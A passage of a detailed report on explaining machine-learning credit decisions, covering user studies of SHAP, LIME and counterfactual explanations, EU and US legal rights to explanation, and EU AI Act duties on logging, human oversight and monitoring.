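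Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half of them saw plots with rearranged feature names that made the least important features appear the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. About two thirds of all participants considered it ready. SHAP users read their plots less accurately than users of the additive model did. Everyone had a tool, so the study doesn't show whether the tools helped or hindered people in finding problems.

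Expertise seems to affect how people use SHAP more than how well they read it. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 experts and 11 novices analyze data on the Titanic's passengers. The novices let the SHAP plots guide their exploration and risked relying on them too much, while the experts used them selectively to check their own hypotheses. On ten questions about the model, the novices scored 81% and the experts 74%, but with so few people the difference means little.

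### Finding an error in one case

Two studies with the same three professional fraud analysts most closely resemble the work of checking individual decisions. The analysts reviewed real purchases from an online retailer, most of which had risk scores too uncertain for the retailer to approve or reject automatically.

The first study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), used a sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent. Analysts were right 62% of the time when they saw only the purchase data, but only 51% of the time, no better than guessing, when they also saw the model's score. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy to 59% with LIME and 60% with SHAP, but neither improvement over the score alone was statistically significant.

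In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 purchases per condition. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

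The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Approving a fraudulent purchase counted as a loss of three times its price, and blocking a genuine one counted as a loss of 0.8 times its price. Approving a genuine purchase counted as earning four times its price, because the customer might return.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Frauds caught |
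|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 | 49% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 38% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 39% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 39% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 30% |

Adding LIME or SHAP to the score did not significantly change the quality of the analysts' decisions, and SHAP significantly slowed them down. Yet the analysts felt sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 27% with SHAP, compared with 24% with the score alone. They rated the fake explanations as poor information but decided about as well with them as with the real ones.

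The study had only three analysts and about 75 frauds per condition, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The analysts also saw SHAP first and the fake explanations last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. Still, the result agrees with a 2019 experiment, cited by Kumar and colleagues, that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

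This is unsurprising, because attributions don't test whether the input data is correct. To find an error, a reader needs information that the model didn't have. An explanation can show the reader where to apply that information, but a professional who already sees the full file may not need the help.

### When accurate information misleads

True information can also make people less critical. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), 83 people judged whether eight law graduates would pass the US bar exam, with help from a model. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

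All participants saw the candidate's profile and the prediction. One group also saw accuracy statistics, and another saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's data and profiles of similar candidates. People who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with about 70% in the other two groups. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed problems with race or gender. Fewer did in the other groups, and nobody worked out the model's full rule.

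Correll and colleagues did not test SHAP or LIME, and they deliberately left out measures of feature importance, which would have revealed that the model used only race and gender. Their result is more relevant to how a bank presents a decision, because a letter full of correct but irrelevant details could make a bad refusal look justified.

### Which errors an explanation can expose

Unlike a fraud analyst, a refused applicant knows their own circumstances but usually can't see the data or the model. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish between recourse and contestability, either of which the applicant may want. Recourse means learning what to change to get a better decision next time. Contestability means having information that gives the applicant grounds to demand that the decision be revoked. This information must show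 a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove one.

Counterfactual explanations are easy to understand and don't require access to the model's internal workings. How useful a counterfactual or an attribution is for challenging a decision depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Would an attribution expose it? | Would a counterfactual expose it? | More direct check |
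|---|---|---|---|
| False data, such as someone else's missed payment | Only if the bank names that feature and the applicant spots the mistake | Only if the bank chooses the counterfactual about that payment | Show the applicant the data |
| Coding fault, such as dividing debt by monthly instead of yearly income | Rarely, since it doesn't show that the value is wrong | Yes, if it states the required ratio and the applicant can calculate their own | Recalculate the inputs from the original documents |
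| Biased model that refuses one district too often | It may point to the postcode, but not show whether the effect is justified | It may show that the postcode mattered, but not the pattern across applicants | Compare outcomes across many cases |
| Wrong threshold, such as 50 instead of 75 | No, because the score is the same | Only if it states the threshold and the reader knows the correct one | Compare the decision record with the bank's policy |
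| Unlawful ground, such as the applicant's sex | It can provide a lead, but an attribution of zero doesn't rule it out | Yes, if changing only that feature reverses the decision | Check the inputs and run the model with that feature changed |

A counterfactual can expose the coding fault if it mentions the miscalculated ratio. Suppose an applicant owes 10,000 and earns 40,000 a year, so the debt-to-income ratio is 0.25, but the program mistakenly divides by monthly income and gets 3. The applicant can see that something is wrong if the bank writes that it would have approved a ratio below 0.4, but not if it writes that a longer credit history would have helped. Huang and Grote therefore think asking applicants to confirm their data is an easier and more reliable way to find input errors.

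A counterfactual can be strong evidence that a decision was based on an unlawful ground. If an employer would have interviewed a rejected applicant had they been white, with everything else unchanged, the applicant has a clear basis for a challenge. But a model may use a postcode that closely tracks race instead of race itself, and then changing race alone has no effect. A counterfactual about one person also does not prove that the model disadvantages the whole group, and similar results for all groups would not prove that the model treated that person fairly.

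Sometimes the data and code are correct, but a pattern that holds for most people doesn't fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" gives him a good argument against the prediction, provided he knows enough medicine to recognise it.

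### Choosing the right counterfactual

Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, so a bank can choose which one to send. If the missed payment listed in the refused loan application is an error, a counterfactual about debt won't help the applicant find it.

Software usually searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision, which is more useful for getting a different decision next time than for challenging this one. Useful advice tends to suggest things a person can change, such as gaining a year of work experience, and leave out things they can't, such as race, which might be unlawful grounds for the decision. Huang and Grote argue that if changing an applicant's race would have reversed a decision, the applicant should be able to challenge it, even if some smaller change would also have reversed it.

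Checking each suspect feature separately can miss a wrong decision that depends on a combination of features. For example, an employer's model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were changed. If each feature has one alternative value, testing every combination takes up to seven checks for three suspect features and up to 1,023 for ten.

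Huang and Grote propose letting people test input changes of their own choosing on the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. This would make it harder for a bank to send only the counterfactuals that suit it. The limit is necessary because many queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. Case workers cost money. People might also use what they learn to game the system, which would probably favour those who are already well off.

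### Explanation Cards

Even applicants who accept a refusal may draw the wrong conclusions from a counterfactual. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests increasing the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn an extra $5,000 a year and save it for two years. She is likely to make three assumptions:

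- Monotonicity: a balance above $14,000 will also be enough.
- Stability of the counterfactual: the advice will still be valid when she is 34 and earns $55,000.
- Stability around the input: the same change would work for people in a similar position.

All three can fail, because a counterfactual only establishes that the model gives a favourable prediction for one exact combination of values. Günther and colleagues show a case, using a random forest trained on US income data, in which working more hours than the counterfactual suggests would reverse the favourable prediction.

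They define stability mathematically. Let f(x) be the model's score for approval and t the minimum needed. A counterfactual c is stable if there are limits l and u, with l < c < u for every feature, such that

f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u

If the model can be any continuous function, a counterfactual without either kind of stability gives no information about how the model treats a random sample of other people, unless the bank can make another guarantee, such as that the counterfactual is the smallest possible change. Monotonicity alone doesn't help. A counterfactual with a known region of stability is informative.

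An Explanation Card states these limits in plain language. In an example based on German credit data, the card advises a refused applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. Saving more will also work, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, a condition few people would guess. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might. The card also says that the same advice applies to other applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings.

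The region is easy to find in this example because the model is a single decision tree. Each test on the path to the approval limits one feature, and the prediction stays the same within all these limits. A boosted model with hundreds of trees has no single path that gives the limits. If the region is tiny, the applicant can at least see from the card that the advice is fragile.

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP. A plot of the SHAP values for age may rise with age across patients even though the model would give a particular patient a lower risk if they were older. This can happen because the attributions of other features can also change with age. To check for this, the software takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age in the model, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as dotted lines. If the lines are far apart,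 the doctor should not use the SHAP plot to judge the effect of age.

A person cannot tell from a card that the bank recorded the wrong balance, and the card's advice may no longer hold once the bank retrains the model. Günther and colleagues leave user testing to future research. Testing matters most for the SHAP card, because few of the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues could accurately describe simpler plots, even with a tutorial.

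## What explanation does the law owe to the person affected?

The law in the EU, the United States and the UK requires lenders to explain at least some refusals. None of the rules below mentions LIME or SHAP. They set out what the applicant must be able to learn and let the lender choose how to produce that information.

| Rule | Who must explain | When | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that makes an automated decision | On request | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
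| EU Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | The lender, if it assessed creditworthiness with automated processing of personal data | On request | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and its effect on the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, which is the body that uses a high-risk system | After a decision that seriously affects the person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
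| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender | With the refusal, or on request afterwards | The specific principal reasons |
| UK GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | After the decision | Information about the decision and a way to contest it |

### A phone contract for €10 a month

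The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, gave the most detailed reading of the GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case arose from a dispute in Vienna. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The court ruled on what explanation the agency owed her.

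The agency had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this did not explain the score. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had sent CK nothing more. CK challenged the city's decision before a court in Vienna, which asked an expert what she should receive. The expert listed:

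- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula
- the value that she got for each factor
- the ranges within which different data get the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the account against other cases. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

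The Court of Justice held that CK could require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand either. The agency could not avoid the duty by pointing out how complex its calculation was. The explanation is meant to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without knowing the reasons. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court added that people must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how it used them.

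The Court also said that the judges in Vienna could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. Lenders do not have to provide one.

Another part of Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which lets them check it. An applicant who suspects that the missed payment belongs to someone else can ask for the record, whether or not the explanation includes it.

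Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket rule. CK may still never see the formula, but a court that has the model can test whether the explanation matches it, which she could not do.

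### When a score counts as a decision

A bank that buys credit scores may not know how the agency calculated them, and the agency can say that the bank made the decision. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, made this argument after a bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights.

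In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument for cases where the score plays a determining role. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low, so the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Otherwise, as the German court had pointed out, nobody would owe OQ a full explanation, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank would not have the information.

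Under the ruling, Article 22 may still apply when a bank says a person makes the final decision, if its employees nearly always follow the score. If they weigh the score against other evidence and often depart from it, Article 22 may not apply, and the applicant may have to rely on another rule.

### Two newer EU rights

The Consumer Credit Directive covers some of these mixed decisions because it doesn't require automated processing to be the sole basis of the decision. Since 20 November 2026, consumers whose creditworthiness a lender assesses with automated processing have been entitled to ask for human intervention. That includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision.

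Article 86 of the AI Act applies to more than lending. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including credit scoring. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

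This right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it may add little for a consumer who can use the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. It is also unclear when the right starts to apply. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the rules that classify lending systems as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex postpones those rules without mentioning Article 86, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk before then. Systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

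BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues for a demanding interpretation of the article, in which the information must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The GDPR itself may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating amendments to it when the changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026.

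### Principal reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, long before lenders used boosted trees, American law has required them to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough.

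The official commentary on Regulation B requires the lender's stated reasons to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored. The commentary does not set a number of reasons, though it suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with the average of all applicants, or compared with the average of people who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. Suppose a scorecard adds up these risk points:

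| | High debt | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Average of all applicants | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| Difference from all applicants | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Difference from those who only just passed | 8 | 11 | 5 |

The main reason is high debt in one comparison and the missed payment in the other, and the commentary allows both. For an additive scorecard like this one, marginal SHAP gives exactly the same differences if the baseline is the same group of applicants. In that case, SHAP is another way to do a calculation that American regulators accepted decades ago.

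A model with interactions has no fixed number of points for each factor, so the match is no longer exact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, addressed such models in two circulars. In 2022, it told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when they use a complex algorithm. It also noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In 2023, it added that lenders cannot pick the closest reason on a sample form if it does not reflect the actual reason. The CFPB can withdraw these circulars because they are guidance, but the duty to give accurate and specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B.

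### The UK's safeguards

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it easier for organisations to take significant decisions by automated means, while keeping tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. As safeguards, organisations must give people information about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and let them obtain human intervention. Under the UK's version of Article 15, people can still request meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take account of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment but do not have to follow it, because the EU court delivered it after Brexit.

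### Would SHAP or LIME satisfy these rules?

In the earlier example of the refused loan, SHAP compared the applicant with one who had no marks and attributed 35 points to high debt, 15 to the missed payment and 10 to the short credit history. A bank could list these three reasons in that order in a letter to the applicant.

In the United States, the letter would probably be acceptable in form because the model scored all three factors, even though the short history made no difference to the refusal. The bank would still have to show that its ranking reflects the model and be ready to justify its baseline.

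The GDPR standard is harder to meet with attributions alone. The applicant would learn some of the data that the bank used, but a feature can get an attribution of zero and still have affected the calculation. A full list of inputs from the decision record is a better answer to the question of which data the bank used. The attributions also would not show how different data would have changed the result. For that, the bank can run the model three more times and write:

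*We would have approved your application if you had not had high debt, or if you had not had a missed payment. A longer credit history would not have changed our decision.*

This follows the Court's hint more closely than any list of points, and it is easier to understand.

Article 86 also requires an account of the system's role. SHAP produces the same numbers whether the bank refused the applicant automatically or an employee considered the score for an hour. Only the decision record can show which happened.

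LIME can also give the same explanation to an applicant a bank approved and one it refused, and a second run may produce different reasons for the same applicant. The bank would struggle to defend such reasons as the principles it actually applied.

There is a good argument that these objections set the standard too high. The laws require main reasons that an ordinary person can understand. The Court of Justice ruled out the full formula, which is the most exact account of a complex model. It relied on official guidelines under which the organisation should find simple ways to tell people the criteria behind a decision. Article 86 requires only the main elements, and the American commentary allows two methods that can disagree about the principal reason. Any short explanation of a large model must leave something out, so an attribution that gets the main factors right may give the applicant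 what the law requires.

This seems right about simplification, but the European standard concerns what the organisation actually applied, and the American one concerns the factors it actually scored. An attribution can be simple and still name the wrong factors, as some of the tools did when Blattner and colleagues tested them on consumer-lending models. CK's case shows what can happen without a check. She was refused for bad credit, then received a simple account that suggested her credit was good. A bank that wants to use SHAP for its letters should first test it on its own model, then rerun the model for each refusal to check the reasons before sending them.

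### Rating the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to measure how well XAI methods fit the Act. They selected ten methods that appeared in at least ten of 30 recent surveys. They rated each method on seven properties, from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully present), based on the research literature. ChatGPT produced the initial ratings, and the researchers then revised every one.

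The legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article requires. For Article 86, an explanation must contain no irrelevant features, miss no relevant ones, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and be short. It should also be hard to manipulate, which counts half as much as a mandatory property. These properties form three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Each group's score is a weighted average:

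group score = Σ (legal weight × rating ÷ 5) ÷ Σ legal weight

The overall score is the plain average of the three group scores. SHAP scores (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.80, the highest of the ten methods. The table compares it with LIME, Anchors (which looks for short if-then rules) and DiCE (which searches for counterfactuals). The totals for LIME and DiCE follow from the published ratings and formula.

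| Method | No irrelevant features | No missing features | Stability | Resistance to manipulation | Brevity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

The scale makes weak methods look better than they are. The formula divides ratings by 5, so a method with none of the properties still scores 0.20, and LIME's 0.40 is not far above that minimum.

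SHAP's lead depends largely on its two top marks for faithfulness. Sovrano and colleagues reserve these marks for exact SHAP values and note that approximations can do worse. Even exact values can assign importance to features that are irrelevant in Marques-Silva and Huang's sense. If both marks were 3 instead of 5, SHAP's score would fall to 0.67, just below that of Anchors. The ranking stayed the same when Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not test changes to the ratings, which matter more here.

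The study presents its scores as a guide for choosing methods, not as proof of compliance. Used that way, they support choosing SHAP over LIME. They can't show that SHAP is good enough, because they only compare the ten methods with each other, and the AI Act sets no minimum score.

An earlier legal analysis is less favourable to SHAP. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared the needs of company directors, people affected by decisions, developers and operators under European and partly German law. They concluded that each area of law requires explanations with different properties, and that no current method fully meets these requirements. The main gaps were correctness, their term for faithfulness, and reliable estimates of how far to trust an explanation. They said that neither LIME nor SHAP guarantees correctness.

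Some of the requirements that Fresz and colleagues consider don't depend on the choice of method, so an organisation could use the best one available and still fail to meet them. People may need a way to object to an explanation as well as to the decision, and the organisation may need to keep the explanation in a form that others can examine later. If an explanation is ambiguous, the organisation may also have to record how the employee who used it understood it.

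### Reasons that justify a refusal

An explanation can accurately describe a bad reason for a decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) takes this point much further than most legal criticism of SHAP and LIME. It uses credit scoring to argue that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which a firm formally complies with transparency rules without giving people anything of substance. It borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is why others should accept it. Attributions belong to the context of discovery. The paper argues that in dealings with consumers, a business fulfils the promise of a right to explanation only if it can justify its system's decisions by legal, procedural and social norms.

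For the refused loan, "high debt added 35 points" explains the score. A justification of the refusal would have to show that people with this much debt default more often, that the bank may lawfully use the information, that its limit of 50 follows from a reasonable lending policy, and that it applied the policy correctly to this applicant. Even an accurate SHAP explanation provides none of this.

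Some laws already require part of such a justification. The German provision quoted in the *SCHUFA* judgment allows businesses to use a score in contract decisions only if the data behind it can be shown, by a recognised statistical method, to be relevant to the predicted behaviour, and if the score does not rest on address data alone. To meet the first condition, a lender would need repayment records from many borrowers. However, the German court that heard OQ's case seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with the GDPR.

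The right to explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet* is narrower. CK was entitled to learn the principles that the agency actually applied, but the judgment does not require the agency to convince her that they were good. The explanation is still useful because she needs to know the principles before she can challenge them. If the agency had told her that her address lowered her score, she could have asked a court whether using her address was lawful.

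*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* is therefore persuasive about what a fair credit decision requires, but less persuasive as a reason to abandon technical explanations. A bank could write an excellent legal justification for refusing people with high debt and a missed payment, then send it to an applicant whom the model had refused for a different reason. To rule that out, someone has to check what the model did with that applicant's data.

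## Do traceability rules ask for explanations, records or monitoring?

A bank can check what its model did with an applicant's data only if it still has both the data and the model. The laws that give people a right to an explanation mostly leave it to the bank to keep both. Other rules deal with records and monitoring directly. The most detailed are in the EU AI Act, while bank supervisors in the United States and Canada rely on guidance about model risk. Neither the Act nor the US guidance requires LIME, SHAP or any other particular explanation method. Both emphasize monitoring more than explanations of single outputs, so a bank might ask whether good monitoring makes those explanations unnecessary.

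### The EU AI Act, duty by duty

The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer. The table follows the wording in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | LIME or SHAP output |
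|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Technical documentation showing that the system complies | Useful as test evidence |
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically | Beside the point |
| 13 | Provider | Information that lets deployers interpret the output | Useful, and the instructions must describe it if the system offers it |
| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | Effective human oversight | Useful, but not required |
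| 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer | Keeping the logs for at least six months | Beside the point |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitoring the system in operation | Useful at most as a warning sign |
| 72 | Provider | Collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life | Useful at most as a warning sign |

### Logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that its functioning can be traced to a degree that suits its purpose. These records must help identify when the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the deployer monitor it, but Article 12 does not require them to help explain a decision to the person affected.

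The article lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. These logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit scoring. A provider could therefore log the time, model version and score for each loan application, leave out the applicant's inputs, and argue that this is enough. The bank would know that version 3 gave an applicant 70 points on 10 March, but it could not rerun the model or calculate SHAP values for that application.

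A supervisor could reply that a credit model's purpose is to assess individuals, so an appropriate level of traceability has to cover individual refusals. That seems the better reading of the article, but its wording is open to others.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, writes that organisations whose records do little more than meet the formal requirements often discover after a failure that they cannot reconstruct what happened or why. Of the four kinds of decision system compared in the paper, systems of fixed rules can supply all the necessary evidence, combinations of rules and machine learning some of it, and classical machine learning systems only a minimum. The comparison is analytical, so it does not show how often real logs lack this evidence.

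Adding SHAP values to a log would not fill this gap, because nobody could check them without the inputs.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other EU or national laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Six months is short for lending. An applicant refused in March may complain in October, and many defaults happen more than six months into a loan. If the log has been deleted by then, the lender can't compare it with the outcome. Banks must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law, so their retention period may depend on that law.

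Harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones, could supply the missing list of events. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight in 2025. A provider that does not apply the relevant standards in full must document how it will comply instead.

### Documentation and instructions

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation has to show authorities that the system meets the Act's requirements. SHAP results from testing could support a claim about which features the model uses, but the provider can also rely on other tests.

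The documentation covers the system as a whole, and providers must keep it available for ten years after the system goes on the market. If a log lasts only six months, an authority investigating a complaint a year later may be able to learn how the provider designed the model but not what happened to the applicant.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions to deployers must state the expected accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

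Because of that qualification, a provider doesn't have to build in LIME or SHAP under this article, but if it does, it has to describe the feature. The instructions must be complete and correct, so they should at least state the variant, the settings, the baseline and whether the attributions explain a score or a decision.

A bank that buys a model from a supplier would benefit most from Article 13, because the instructions must also cover, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A refused applicant benefits only indirectly, since the article does not entitle them to read the instructions.

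### Human oversight

Article 14 comes closest to mentioning LIME and SHAP. It requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Explanation tools are therefore one possible aid to oversight. A provider could instead offer a model that people can read directly, or train the overseers to interpret its output.

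The same article requires that overseers be able to notice anomalies, override an output and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An explanation tool can undermine that awareness, as the overconfident fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment showed.

Adding SHAP charts to the employee's screen therefore does not show that the oversight works. A provider would have better evidence if it gave employees some cases with known errors and counted how many they caught with and without the charts.

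### Monitoring and incidents

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system as the instructions describe and to pass relevant information to the provider. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. Banks fulfil the basic monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

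Article 72 gives the provider a broader duty. The provider must actively collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use, to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. This effort must be proportionate to the risks. A change in the average SHAP values could prompt a closer look, but it would not show whether the model had become less accurate or less fair.

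A bank that develops its own model has this duty too. The Act lets banks meet most quality management system requirements through financial services law, but not the one for post-market monitoring. They may build the monitoring into their existing systems if it provides equivalent protection.

Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. These include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a credit model could count. The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A preserved model is more useful for tracing than a stored explanation because investigators can rerun it with any inputs they like.

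Authorities also get more direct evidence than attributions. They can request the logs and, where necessary for their work, have full access to the documentation and the training and testing data. They can obtain the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor, which can use this access to test the model directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend.

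### Later dates, mostly the same duties

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
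| AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. "Cosmetic" is largely accurate for traceability, because Osborne Clarke's copy shows no changes to the duties in Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26.

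The Omnibus did change some related provisions. Under Article 11, small mid-cap companies can now use the simplified documentation form meant for smaller firms. The European Commission can also limit duties such as logging for AI in some regulated products if the product's own rules already give equal or better protection.

A larger change affects monitoring plans. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a template. Providers will still need a plan but will have more freedom over its contents. If the Commission publishes the guidance on the deadline, providers of credit models will have three months to use it.

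The start date for Article 72 is less clear. The postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 11 to 14, 19 and 26, but Article 72 is in a different chapter, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. However, the purpose of Article 72 is to check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply, for systems that the Act does not yet classify as high-risk. A lender could therefore reasonably treat December 2027 as the start of this duty as well.

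Even then, many credit models may stay outside the rules for years, because systems already in use are exempt until their design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, a bank could retrain a model every few months without ever having to log its decisions under the Act.

### The US guidance of April 2026

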